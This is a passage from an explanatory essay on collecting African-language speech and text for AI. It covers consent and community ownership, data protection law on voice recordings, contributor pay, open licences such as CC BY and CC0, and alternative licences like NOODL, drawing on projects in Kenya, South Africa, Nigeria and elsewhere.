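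| Lack of computing power and demand | Mostly inference | Little, unless funders also pay for computers |

The causes are listed from most to least certain, not in order of importance. School policy is near the bottom because nobody can observe what would have happened if Senegal's schools had taught in Wolof for the last fifty years. It may still be the main reason there is so little Wolof text.

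Changes in governance can help most where text or willing speakers already exist. The Jehovah's Witnesses' website holds most of the Fongbe words that Adjovi and colleagues found, and a change in its terms would make them available for training immediately, though the text would still be religious. For everyday Fongbe, someone would have to pay people to write or record it, and agree with them on what happens to it afterwards.

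## Whose consent is needed to collect a language?

A project that collects language data may need speakers' agreement to be recorded, writers' permission to use their texts, the community's agreement to the project, and a decision about who will own the dataset. People often call all four "consent", but a project can have any one without the others.

Speakers, authors and communities consent separately, and a team can own recordings without the consent of any of them. Suppose a team wants Fongbe speech for a clinic's phone line and decides to use a book of folk tales. If it pays fifty people to read from the book and they all sign a form, but it photocopies the book without asking the author and never tells the town about the project, it has only the speakers' consent. If the author licenses the tales but the team secretly records people telling them at a wedding, it has only the author's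 permission. If the town assembly approves the project and the mayor orders council staff to read from the photocopies, the community has agreed but the readers had no real choice. If a radio station closes and leaves the town its old tapes of presenters reading the tales, the town owns the recordings, but the presenters, the author and the residents have never agreed to their use in training a speech recogniser.

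Real projects run into the same problem with texts. *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting text and speech in three Kenyan languages. One of them, Kidaw'ida, has about half a million speakers and few publications apart from a Bible and a hymn book. Some contributors wanted to copy sentences from the Bible, but most local-language Bibles in Kenya are under copyright. The team told them to use the Bible only for inspiration, for instance by writing about something a Bible story brought to mind.

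### Language communities and data communities

In June 2025 the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, held a panel on African language data. Melissa Omino, who directs a centre for intellectual property and information technology at Strathmore University in Kenya, distinguished the language community from the data community there, according to the captions in IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025). The language community is everyone who speaks a language and has kept it alive, while the data community is the much smaller group that makes datasets from it.

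The people recorded can be a very small share of those who speak a language. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. It includes 788 Maasai speakers, about one in every 2,700 people who speak the language.

Omino argued that consent and ownership are "two completely different things". Someone who consents says yes or no once, while an owner can keep setting terms. Under Omino's proposal, a team would consult the community before asking individuals, check back with it later, and get its permission before sharing the data with anyone else. The community could veto harmful uses or take its data elsewhere.

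One reason to seek more than individual consent is that a dataset can affect people who never contributed to it. If fraudsters used Maasai recordings to build a convincing voice for phone scams, every Maasai speaker with a phone would be at risk. *SAFARI* (2026) collected stereotypes about groups that had not consented. Its researchers phoned participants in several African countries and, with their informed consent, asked each for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country.

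These examples are a good argument for consulting more people but a weaker one for ownership, since a law against phone fraud would protect Maasai speakers no matter who owned the recordings. Ownership adds bargaining power, because an owner can turn down a company that offers nothing in return.

### Who could agree on behalf of Hausa speakers?

Nobody has the authority to speak for all Hausa speakers, who live in Nigeria, Niger and other countries. Nigeria's government can't make agreements for people in Niger, and a traditional ruler or a writers' association would have an even weaker claim. Similarly, more than 25 million people speak Somali across the Horn of Africa, but Wanzare and colleagues collected their Somali data in Kenya, where its speakers live mainly in three counties. Leaders in one of those counties, Garissa, have no obvious right to approve a dataset that companies will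 use in Mogadishu.

One could reply that a project needs permission only for its own recordings, not for the language. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project that set up an Indigenous advisory committee to help design the collection. The project excludes taboo cultural material. Google will also use the recordings, and the committee has a say in whether they become open to everyone.

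A committee of this kind is practical, but it provides little of what Omino wants. If leaders in Garissa refused a project, another team could still record Somali in the next county without their consent.

Community leaders may also favour some speakers over others. Wanzare and colleagues recruited through local mobilisers, many of them leaders or respected figures, and gave priority to dialects common in the media so that more people would understand the recordings. They recorded only two Kalenjin dialect groups, which account for 60% to 70% of the language's speakers. Samburu made up 3% of the Maasai recordings. Because the team chose the dialects itself, we don't know that leaders caused this uneven coverage. But a community's approval doesn't guarantee that everyone in it is represented. Deshni Govender, another IGF panellist, pointed out that exploitation also happens within African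 countries, in the name of open collaboration.

Leaving leaders out wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers or their funder would then choose the dialects. Omino wants researchers to consult the community first and then ask each person for consent, so a chief couldn't sign for anyone else. Quotas can help, but they are hard to meet. Wanzare and colleagues set targets that would have made at least 45% of their contributors 40 or older, but fewer than 9% of those whose age they recorded were over 40.

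A veto could even stop people from using their own language. Omino would limit it to harmful uses of community data, which would leave a Hausa novelist free to train a model on her own books. But it is hard to decide what is harmful. Wanzare and colleagues had native speakers advise them on taboos in discussions of health, which is sensible when choosing questions to ask strangers. But a council that applied the same taboos to a chatbot could block advice on contraception for the teenagers who most need it. Agreeing on a short list of forbidden uses, such as voice cloning and surveillance, before recording starts would be safer than allowing an open-ended veto.

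Elikplim Sabblah, who advises on AI policy in Ghana, drew the opposite conclusion from shared ownership. Sabblah told the panel that proverbs and stories in African oral traditions belong to the community, so the data and models should be open to all. This is a strong objection to letting any one body control a language, but a community can own something jointly and still deny outsiders, including companies, free access to it.

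Consultation also takes time, and Marivate, who supports community ownership, acknowledges that building trust limits how fast datasets can grow. Marivate warns that researchers may come to see low-resource languages as too ethically fraught to work on, and advises them to build one well-checked, community-owned dataset for a local need instead of scraping millions of words. Such a dataset would suit the clinic's phone line, but a general chatbot needs far more text.

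### When is a voice personal data?

A recording is personal data if someone can work out whose voice it is. Whether it is also biometric data, which usually gets stronger protection, depends on how it is used. Kenya's *Data Protection Act* of 2019 defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of a person's characteristics, and lists voice recognition alongside fingerprinting and retinal scanning. Under Nigeria's 2023 act, biometric data is sensitive when its purpose is to identify a person uniquely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*. South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* of 2013 defines biometrics as a technique of personal identification, and also lists voice recognition as an example.

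In all three countries, then, a recording of someone describing a maize field is probably ordinary personal data until someone turns it into a voiceprint that can identify the speaker. A team that builds speech recognition may never make a voiceprint, but anyone can once the recordings are public. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which presents a dataset for translating Nigerian speech, describes a plan to prohibit users from trying to identify the speakers.

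Removing names doesn't make a voice recording anonymous. Under Kenya's act, data is anonymous only if the person is no longer identifiable. Wanzare and colleagues replaced names with numbers, but a relative could still recognise a speaker's voice, and details such as dialect help strangers narrow down who is speaking.

The act also requires consent to be free, specific and informed. Recording Law's *Kenya Data Privacy Laws* (2026), a compliance guide, explains that consent isn't free if it is a non-negotiable part of terms and conditions, or if it combines several purposes without asking about each. This is hard for an open dataset to satisfy, because it is meant to be used for purposes nobody has thought of yet. A project could at least ask separately about research, commercial products and synthetic voices.

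The law covers text as well. Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* let organisations collect personal data from publications and databases, but only as far as the person has permitted. Scraping a forum where people discuss their illnesses may therefore break the law even if every post is public.

All of these rights belong to the people the data describes, so someone who isn't in the recordings has no say under these laws in what others do with the language.

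### Can a speaker take a recording back?

Nigerians can withdraw their consent at any time, according to PwC's *Regulatory Alert August 2023*. Kenyans can too, but according to Recording Law, withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of their data unlawful. Withdrawal is hard to put into practice once other people have copies of the data.

*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 3,000 hours of recordings in seven South African languages. If one of its 2,340 speakers withdrew her consent, the team should be able to find her recordings, because it labelled each one with a code and stored personal details separately. It would then have to remove them from the public copies on Hugging Face and Zenodo, an archive meant to preserve datasets permanently. It couldn't delete copies that other people had already downloaded. Wanzare and colleagues are in a slightly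 better position because users of their collection have to fill in a request form, so the team at least knows whom to contact.

Removing her recordings from a trained model is harder still. Each recording used in training slightly changes many of the numbers inside the model, so there is no single part to delete. The surest method is to retrain the model without her recordings. Both collections come from African Next Voices, which is part of the training data for Meta's Omnilingual ASR. Meta is unlikely to retrain that model for one speaker who contributed an hour.

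Deleting a speaker's recordings is still worthwhile, because anyone who has them can try to clone her voice, whereas a speech recogniser only produces text. She can't replace her voice as she could a stolen password. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) warns in its *Guidance Note on Biometric Data* (2025) that misuse of biometrics can cause irrevocable harm.

The African Languages Lab promises contributors more control than most projects do. According to Wang and colleagues, people who use its All Voices app to translate sentences or record speech can withdraw consent at any time. But the same consent covers open-source distribution, after which the Lab can't recall every copy. Once other users approve a translation, the app also reuses it as a source sentence for new translations. If a Yoruba speaker withdraws a sentence that someone else has since translated into Twi,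 it isn't clear whether the Twi sentence must also be removed.

The promise is easier to keep for data that the Lab doesn't release publicly. Some of its agreements with communities restrict release, and the Lab reviews researchers' requests for access. For public data, the team could more realistically promise that contributors can withdraw completely until the release date, and that afterwards it will delete its own copies and notify every user it knows of.

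### Rules for collecting data, and what projects do

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are the best-known rules for data about Indigenous peoples. The Australian project follows them together with the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict when a community uses its authority under CARE to limit the reuse that FAIR encourages. Neither set includes a rule for deciding who prevails, which is partly why the project needs a committee.

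African projects have gone further on individual consent than on community control. One example is *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset for making chatbots refuse harmful requests. Its contributors might have to read hate speech or material about self-harm, so the team warned them in advance and gave them safety training, extra time and access to support. The team also used models to generate some of the prompts, to reduce contributors' exposure to disturbing material. The table compares its consent and pay with those of other projects.

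| Project | How contributors agreed | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wanzare and colleagues, Kenya | Read the terms and accepted them before creating a profile | 2,000 shillings ($16) per approved hour |
| Marivate and colleagues, South Africa | Signed a contract | Different rates for different languages |
| Mbogho and colleagues, Kenya | Signed a form before recorded conversations | Small stipends |
| *NaijaS2ST*, Nigeria | Gave informed consent | $15 for about 250 sentences |
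| *AfriGuard*, several countries | Signed a form | More than the average daily wage |

Pay per approved hour can look higher than what readers earn per hour of work. In a pilot by Wanzare and colleagues, an hour of recording yielded about 350 read sentences, but an hour of approved speech required 800 to 1,000. A reader would therefore have to record for two to three hours to earn the $16 paid for an approved hour, or about two cents a sentence. *NaijaS2ST* paid six cents a sentence, though its sentences may have been longer. Wanzare and colleagues say that all their rates were above Kenya's minimum wage.

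Money can also make consent less free. More than half of the Kenyan contributors were students or unemployed, and some may have needed the $16 too much to worry about the terms. For Maasai and Somali, recruitment coordinators earned 700 shillings for each person who completed an hour of approved speech. This gave coordinators a reason to discourage people from dropping out. Paying them by the day would avoid this.

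Paying participants while preventing fraud creates a privacy problem. Marivate and colleagues required identity documents and face checks to prevent fraud, so applicants had to provide biometric data before recording. Many of the Kenyan participants were uncomfortable giving their ID and phone numbers, which the team needed to pay them.

Wanzare and colleagues had approval from a university review board and a national research permit, and *AfriGuard* also had ethics approval. Review boards mainly consider risks to participants. They are a useful check on a consent form, but they don't give the other two million Maasai speakers a say.

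Marivate wants researchers to publish who did the work, what they earned and who had power over whom. Wanzare and colleagues do much of this, listing the pay for each role and the refreshment budget. They also forbid users to exploit the data or use it for surveillance or discrimination, while Marivate and colleagues forbid voice cloning. But both teams released their data under CC BY, a standard licence that allows any use as long as the user gives credit. The teams probably can't enforce their extra rules, so contributors shouldn't rely on them.

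### Consented speech and scraped text

Adjovi and colleagues point out that most of the text in web corpora was scraped without asking the communities. Sometimes the publisher has explicitly refused, as with the Jehovah's Witnesses' Fongbe pages. Missing consent is harder to see in mixed collections. Wang and colleagues combine translations from their app with large existing corpora, many of them scraped from the web, so the app contributors' consent covers only part of the Lab's data.

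Paying speakers who consent to be recorded can cost less than transcribing their speech. Speakers in the Kenyan collection earned 2,000 shillings an hour, or about $46,000 in total for 3,005 hours. Transcription cost 5,000 shillings an hour, and a team would have to pay for that even if it had recorded the speech secretly.

Scraping is still much faster for languages with a lot of text. At two words a second, the Kenyan recordings contain about 22 million words, a tiny fraction of the billions in web corpora. But for a language with little text, such as Fongbe, five hours of speech at the same speed would contain as many words as Adjovi and colleagues found on all the other Fongbe websites.

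Swivuriso offers some evidence on quality. Speakers read sentences from existing sources, such as a farming magazine and Wikipedia, and also answered questions that native speakers had written in each language. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Whisper on the recordings, and its word error rate was 18.2% on the read speech and 15.8% on the answers. The team attributes the higher rate on read speech to faults in the scraped sentences. One sentence, for example, was in English, and the speaker partly translated it into isiZulu while reading, so the model's correct transcription was counted as an error. In Tshivenda, though, the error rate was much lower on the read speech (6.7%) than on the answers (15.2%).

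Every speaker in Swivuriso had consented, so this comparison can't show that consent itself improves data. It suggests that native speakers write better prompts than a scraper finds. A project that works with a community from the start has more chances to get prompts from native speakers.

### What did contributors think they were agreeing to?

Wanzare and colleagues let contributors ask questions before they signed up, and Marivate and colleagues had them sign formal contracts. Neither team reports testing what contributors had understood. Most of the evidence of their understanding comes from organisers' impressions.

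These impressions suggest that many people have little idea what their recordings could be used for. When the team on a Mozilla Foundation project asked communities what they wanted from AI in their language, some replied that it was "just my language". They became interested once the team explained what was possible, including how it might help their children. IGF's captions attribute this account to Viola Ochola, a Kenyan official. However, the moderator had asked Wanzare the question, and Digital Watch's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025) credits Wanzare with points from the same answer.

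What people want is only slightly clearer. Mbogho and colleagues found that many contributors were keen to preserve their language, but that their initial excitement often faded without reasonable pay. Many of the Kenyan speakers Wanzare and colleagues recruited expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Sabblah reported that some Ghanaian women in business were tired of contributing to data collection. The communities Omino consulted mostly wanted a lasting, shared benefit rather than royalties. These answers may differ because Omino asked about a whole community's benefit, while the other projects were recruiting individuals for paid work.

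Written terms are a poor way to inform people who can't read well, and may exclude them altogether. Of the Kenyan contributors, 64% had been to college or university and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school. Yet people who can't read well have the most to gain from a phone service that understands speech. In *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study of mobile phone data in rural Togo, researchers obtained consent orally and used pictures to explain what phone records contain. Participants often picked up the pictures or rearranged them to make a point. A speech project could do the same with pictures of a phone, a company and a copied voice.

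The team could also check whether contributors understood the explanation by calling fifty of them a month after recording and asking whether a foreign company may sell a product trained on their voices. The correct answer is yes for the Kenyan and South African collections.

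## Who gains when African language data is open?

Anyone may use an open dataset, but turning one into a product takes computers, engineers and money, and large technology companies have the most of these. Critics fear that these companies will use recordings of African speakers to make products, then sell them to those same speakers at prices few can afford. The cases documented so far are milder. African researchers may need open data more than the companies do, because the companies can afford to make their own recordings.

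### What each licence allows

An open licence is a set of standard terms that lets anyone use a work without asking. It matters only where the law would otherwise require permission. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) cites an English judgment from the 1670s, which held that a licence transfers no property and only makes lawful an act that would otherwise be unlawful.

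Many African language projects use licences written by Creative Commons, an American non-profit organisation. These are the main ones:

| Licence | May a company sell products made with the data? | Must users give credit? | Terms for an adapted dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | No | Any |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Any that keep the credit |
| CC BY-SA (share-alike) | Yes | Yes | The same licence |
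| CC BY-NC (non-commercial) | No | Yes | Non-commercial use only |

Suppose a start-up in Kampala downloads Luganda recordings, corrects the transcripts and trains a dictation app. If the recordings are under CC0, it doesn't have to meet any conditions. Under CC BY, it must credit the makers of the dataset and say what it changed. Under CC BY-SA, it must also put the same licence on the corrected transcripts if it publishes them, so a competitor could use them too. Under CC BY-NC, it can't sell the app without separate permission.

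Lawyers haven't settled whether share-alike terms extend to a model trained on the data. If they don't, a company can train on share-alike recordings and keep the model to itself. "Non-commercial" is also vague, and it is unclear whether a charity that charges for calls to its health line would qualify. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) doubt that owners who reserve commercial rights can make much use of them, because data is hard to track once someone has trained a model on it.

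### Why funders want open release

Funders often require CC BY or CC0 for the research they pay for, according to Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026). Creative Commons helped bring this about by working with major funders to standardise on those two.

Open data appeals to funders. A foundation that pays for Hausa recordings wants as many people as possible to use them, and doesn't want to pay a second team to record the same thing. Some funders also want large companies to serve more languages, and a licence that discouraged those companies from using the data would work against that aim. The Gates Foundation has discussed serving more languages with Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*.

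Okorie and Marivate add that open release lets users avoid questions of copyright and privacy. This works better for copyright than for privacy, because a recording of a Maasai farmer is still personal data under Kenyan law, whatever licence the research team puts on it.

Researchers sometimes choose open licences without pressure from a funder. Marivate and colleagues write that they chose CC BY for Swivuriso because they wanted it to be open, although they also think standard licences can undermine community ownership. Their co-author Chijioke Okorie had already designed an alternative licence with Melissa Omino. Okorie and Omino want funders to let grantees choose from a range of open licences.

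### Three open collections

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, launched Common Voice in 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and anyone can download the recordings. The African Next Voices collection includes Swivuriso and the Kenyan recordings by Wanzare and colleagues. WAXAL is a Google project that African universities and companies carried out between 2021 and 2024.

| | Common Voice | African Next Voices | WAXAL |
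|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Over 19,000 hours worldwide | About 9,000 hours | About 14,100 hours, plus 247 from studios |
| Languages | 290, over 80 of them African | 18 | 27 |
| Method | Volunteers read sentences | Paid speakers read sentences and talk freely | People describe pictures, and voice actors read scripts |
| Funders | Mozilla, the Gates Foundation, Meta and others | The Gates Foundation and Meta | Google |
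| Licence | CC0 | CC BY in Kenya and South Africa | CC BY |
| Owner | Nobody reserves any rights | The project teams grant the licence | Google's African partners |

The figures for Common Voice and WAXAL come from *WAXAL* by Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), who count only about 2,340 hours of WAXAL as transcribed. The other 11,760 hours are still useful for pretraining. The collection has kept changing since Google announced it with 21 languages and about 1,250 transcribed hours, so studies that used different versions may not be comparable.

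Common Voice's worldwide total doesn't show how much speech it has in any one African language, because the collection relies on volunteers and grows where someone organises them. Around 2021 it had 2,260 hours of Kinyarwanda, second only to English, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice Adds 16 New Languages*. A much later release had nine hours in six South African languages combined, from 28 speakers.

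African Next Voices is usually said to cover 18 languages, but that count is a little uncertain. Its leaders name only 17 in The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025). Their list includes Sepedi but not Xitsonga, for which Swivuriso has 500 hours, and counting both gives 18.

### What an hour of speech costs

The Gates Foundation gave African Next Voices $2.2 million, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*. Divided by the hours recorded, that is

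$$\frac{\$2{,}200{,}000}{9{,}000\ \text{hours}} \approx \$244\ \text{per hour}$$

This is a low estimate of the full cost because it leaves out Meta's money. Marivate and colleagues thank Meta for a gift but don't say how large it was. If Meta had given $1 million across the whole project, the cost would have been about $356 an hour. The estimate also leaves out any work universities paid for themselves, the texts others supplied for speakers to read, and the cost of keeping the data online.

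The $244 also did not cover a transcript for every hour. Wanzare and colleagues had transcribed about 317 of the 528 hours of unscripted Dholuo speech, so a developer who needs recordings with transcripts can expect to pay more per usable hour.

Only a small part of the money spent reaches speakers. In Kenya, an hour of speech cost $244, of which the speaker received $16 and the transcriber $38, or 22% between them. The rest had to cover checking, recruitment, travel, management and software. Much of that is a one-off cost, so the next hour in the same language would probably be cheaper.

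Even so, open data can save a small company a large expense. Recording 200 hours of Luganda at this price would cost about $49,000, more than the $40,000 Vambo reportedly spent on computing for MORENA.

### What do the owners still own?

Diack and colleagues say WAXAL's partners kept "full ownership" of the recordings, and call the arrangement community-owned. The partners they list are two universities, two companies and the Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda. These organisations belong to what Omino called the data community, but the millions of people who speak the languages own none of the recordings.

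The partners' ownership also gives them little control over recordings they have already released. Creative Commons licences are permanent, so the University of Ghana can't withdraw permission from a company that follows the terms, or charge it for using the Ewe recordings. The university can insist on credit and put different terms on recordings it hasn't released yet. It could also sell a licence that waives the credit requirement, though few companies would pay much for that.

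The partners also gained in other ways. *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) reports that some participants used project money to build their own recording booths. Researchers among the partners have since published the first open dataset of Akan speech from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering. The Makerere study of how many hours of speech a recogniser needs also came out of the project. But these benefits come from doing the work locally, and the partners could have had most of them under a more restrictive licence.

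The Rockefeller Foundation likewise said that datasets paid for by the Lacuna Fund, which supports data for machine learning, would be "locally developed and owned" and open to the international data community. A funder can honestly promise both, but it can't promise that ownership will give the owners any bargaining power after the data is released.

### The argument against equal terms

Okorie and Omino argue that open licences are unfair because they treat all users alike. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

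1. People who use African datasets differ greatly in money, computing power and technical support.
2. A standard open licence gives all of them the same rights on the same conditions.
3. Data is worth more to those who can combine it with other resources, so equal terms bring the largest gains to the richest users.
4. Those users can then sell products to the communities that supplied the data, at prices that many people there can't pay.
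5. Treating people in unequal positions as if they were equal is unjust when it has such results.

They conclude that a licence should let everyone use the data but ask more of better-resourced users.

The differences in resources between users of the data are hard to dispute. The creator of a dataset can choose a licence that requires credit or forbids commercial use, but the same terms apply to Google and to a student in Nairobi.

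Whether equal terms favour the richest depends on the alternative. If the data would otherwise stay closed, openness probably helps a start-up more than it helps Google. Google can pay for its own recordings, as it did with WAXAL, while the start-up may have no other way to get 200 hours of Luganda. If the data would otherwise be free for Africans and costly for Google, equal terms take an advantage away from the start-up. Okorie and Omino want something like this second alternative, so pointing out that start-ups need free data doesn't answer them.

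The last premise draws on a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court in a case brought by Blind SA, an organisation of blind people. The court held that copyright law couldn't require people with visual disabilities to get permission as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. It said fairness sometimes requires treating some people more favourably.

The parallel is imperfect because the court removed an obstacle for blind readers without creating one for sighted readers, whereas Okorie and Omino would add conditions for companies. Giving African developers free computing time would be a closer parallel, and it might also do more for a team whose main problem is a lack of computers. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that licensing is only one way to deal with the inequality.

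They have another argument, which I think is stronger, though it gets less space.

In one example from the article, a Kenyan data scientist and a computer scientist work with farmers to build a dataset of crop images. A grant covers the first few years, after which the project has to support itself. Giving the data away would leave them with nothing to sell, but forbidding commercial use and adaptation would prevent others from improving the dataset or using it to build tools for farmers. The article illustrates such choices with an Igbo proverb about a poor man's two knives, one blunt and the other without a handle. This problem would remain even if every user were equally rich.

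### Looking for a real case

The article's central story is about four African friends, including a maker of Setswana videos whose laptop keeps autocorrecting her words into English. With a grant and many collaborators, they annotate texts in 20 African languages. Their funder releases the annotated texts under CC0, and a global technology company uses them to build a translation tool that local schools, town halls and start-ups can't afford.

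Okorie and Omino based this composite story on conversations with researchers, linguists and start-ups between 2019 and 2024, and they name no real company or product. Parts of it are realistic, such as the funder choosing the licence. The price is the least certain part, because large companies often give translation tools to the public for free, though developers who build on those companies' models have to pay.

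The best-documented case of a large company using these collections is Meta's Omnilingual ASR. According to Keren and colleagues, Meta had funded or otherwise supported three of the projects whose recordings it used: African Next Voices, Common Voice and NaijaVoices, a collection of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba speech. The speakers' recordings helped a rich company, but a developer in Lagos can download the resulting models without paying Meta.

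That is a much better outcome than the one in the story, but it depended on Meta's choice, because CC BY would have let the company keep the models to itself. Meta can still use what it learned in products that make money.

Okorie and Marivate discuss another project, MakerereNLP, to which volunteers in East Africa donated recordings. The data is licensed under CC BY-SA, so a company could sell the volunteers a product made with it. Okorie and Marivate don't report that any company has done so, but this is only weak evidence that none has, because companies rarely publish a list of their training data as Meta did.

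Okorie and Omino have ties to the institutions they criticise. Meta and the Mozilla Foundation helped fund their work, and Omino is on the board of Creative Commons, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*. They also designed the licence that the article recommends, so they have a stake in the answer.

### The argument for openness

African researchers rely heavily on data that others have shared. Okorie and Marivate, who criticize uniform openness, credit openness with much of the growth of Masakhane, which had more than 2,000 researchers by 2024. Few of them could have paid for their own corpora. Marivate and colleagues add that many researchers in poorer countries struggle to obtain restricted datasets. An access form that a company's legal department can complete in an afternoon could prevent a student from using the data.

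Open data also lets people correct mistakes. Native speakers reviewed and corrected the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu parts of the FLORES translation test. They could publish the corrected version because the licence allows adaptation. If the test's makers had kept it closed, other researchers would have had to rely on scores from a faulty test or wait for the makers to fix it.

Benchmarks need compatible licences. PazaBench, for example, draws on six public corpora. If one had been share-alike and another non-commercial, the Microsoft team could have tested models on each separately, but it couldn't have merged and adapted them into a new dataset for release, because the share-alike terms would require it to allow commercial use and the non-commercial terms would forbid that. Licences with different rules for different users would add work, since the team would have to find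 out which rules applied to whom. Okorie and Omino accept that a growing number of licences could confuse researchers.

Restrictions may also deter the companies whose products people use. A Dholuo speaker whose phone comes with Google's keyboard is more likely to benefit if Google can train on Dholuo recordings than if a small firm releases a separate app. Okorie and Marivate note that a company may hesitate to invest in share-alike data if it has to publish its improvements for competitors to use. They even say that licences without restrictions are the only real choice for researchers who want commercial use.

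NaijaVoices points the other way. It uses a non-commercial licence by default, according to CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, an account of a 2025 workshop by the centre that Omino directs. Meta still trained on it, perhaps with separate permission or because it regarded a free model as non-commercial. Either way, the restriction didn't keep a large company away, but it might well deter a start-up that has no lawyer and no relationship with the project, which is the opposite of what the restriction's supporters want.

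One company's behaviour can't show how much restrictions deter others. A direct test would be to offer similar datasets on different terms and see which companies use them. Until someone does this, the evidence is mostly what companies say they would do.

### Who downloads the data?

Nobody has published a good count of who uses these collections. Okorie and Marivate report more than 500,000 downloads of KenCorpus, a collection of Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya text and speech. The number probably counts individual files, so one researcher who downloaded the whole corpus could account for thousands. It also doesn't show how many users were in Kenya.

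Wanzare and colleagues have the request forms for the Kenyan recordings. If they published the number of requests by country and type of organisation, readers could see whether African universities or foreign companies make most of the requests. The forms wouldn't show what users later did with the data.

Examples of reuse in Africa are scattered. Ghana NLP, which builds tools for Ghanaian languages, sells access to some of them and shares other resources openly. Its translation app, Khaya, has thousands of users. In East Africa, Mozilla gave eight projects $50,000 each to build services with Swahili voice technology, according to Speech Technology's *Mozilla's Common Voice Project Supports Projects in Africa*. Those projects got money as well as data, so they don't show how much reuse free data alone would produce.

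The technical benefit is clearer. Diack and colleagues reduced Whisper's average word error rate from 122.5% to 51.2% by fine-tuning the model on WAXAL. Anyone with a suitable computer can make the same improvement.

### What Creative Commons thinks

Creative Commons now agrees with much of the criticism. In its February 2026 post, it writes that its licences "cannot prevent extractive reuse" and that openness has historically favoured those with infrastructure and money. It describes a conflict that arises when a funder requires a community to share data it might not want to share at all. It also asks whether it should use its influence with funders to support other licences where its own are inadequate.

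Creative Commons says it is deliberately avoiding neat conclusions on these questions. It hasn't withdrawn CC BY or told African projects to stop using it. But a funder that insists on CC BY can no longer assume that Creative Commons thinks the licence suits every dataset.

Creative Commons is also working on CC Signals, a set of standard labels that software can read. Dataset owners could use them to ask companies that train AI on their data to give credit, contribute to the community or reinvest in shared resources. Creative Commons plans public testing in 2027. At the 2025 workshop, participants questioned whether anyone could enforce such requests. Sarah Pearson of Creative Commons suggested relying more on technical standards, such as existing ways for websites to opt out, than on new legal rights. If the labels remain requests, they will mostly affect companies that are already willing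 to comply.

Mozilla is experimenting too, working with Maseno University in Kenya and Dholuo speakers on a licence for the speakers' data on Common Voice. The university's reason is that people with a history of being exploited may be reluctant to give their data to foreign companies for nothing. If that is right, insisting on CC0 could reduce how much data people are willing to record.

### When copyright closes a dataset

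Much African-language text isn't open at all. Okorie and Marivate report that when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for local-language material, it replied that they would first need a licensing agreement because models trained on the material could make money. Broadcasters and newspapers hold some of the best text and speech in African languages, and they understandably want to be paid for it.

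The loss of JW300 shows what can happen when researchers build on text they have no clear right to share. JW300 was a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences matched with their translations. It contained religious texts from Jehovah's Witnesses' publications in more than 300 languages. For many African languages it was the largest such collection, and Masakhane's volunteers trained many of their 2020 translation systems on it. Then the copyright holder had it taken down. Okorie and Marivate say this had a major impact on African language technology, but they do not estimate the damage.

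The text was narrow in scope, but losing it still harmed research because a team can't repeat or improve on an earlier experiment without the data. Some researchers who downloaded it early still have copies, which gives them an advantage over newcomers.

A text-mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them with software without asking the owner, would help with part of this. The European Union adopted such exceptions in 2019. African countries have also moved towards more flexible rules. Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 allows fair dealing for purposes such as non-commercial research. A university could reasonably argue that this covers training a model on published text, but a company would have a weaker case. South Africa's parliament passed a bill in 2024 that would allow fair use for research, among other purposes, but President Cyril Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional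 Court instead of signing it.

Neither would necessarily make JW300 available again. A court might let a Nigerian university copy the texts and train a translator but forbid it to publish the corpus. Every team would then have to collect the same pages for itself, and researchers would find it harder to check one another's results.

Broad exceptions would also weaken the licences that critics of openness want. If the law lets anyone train on a work without permission, a company can ignore the owner's conditions on training. A Maasai community would need the same legal right to refuse Google that the Jehovah's Witnesses used to refuse researchers. Limiting the exception to non-commercial research would leave communities some power over companies, but it would not help the start-up in Kampala.

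## Can a licence return the benefits to speakers?

A licence can require some users to give something back, but this works only if they want the data enough to accept the terms and the owner can find out who is using it. Two African licences include such a requirement. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) asks users in rich countries for money or some other benefit, and the Esethu licence charges non-African companies a fee. Teams in Kenya, Uganda and South Africa have released datasets under these licences, but their published reports don't mention any payment from a company.

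### What NOODL requires

Okorie and Omino designed the NOODL licence with other researchers in South Africa and Kenya and launched it in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. In a February 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, Omino says the licence's Igbo name means building up the community. Its designers think it is unfair to give Google and a student in Nairobi the same terms, and the licence is meant to correct this.

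It starts from terms like those of CC BY-SA and adds a duty for users in high-income countries. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, go through it section by section. These are the main terms:

| | Users in developing countries | Users in high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | A payment or other benefit, before use |
| Credit | Required | Required |
| Adapted datasets | Same licence or a compatible one | The same, plus a benefit before sharing |
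| After a breach | Rights end, but return if the user fixes it within 30 days | The same |

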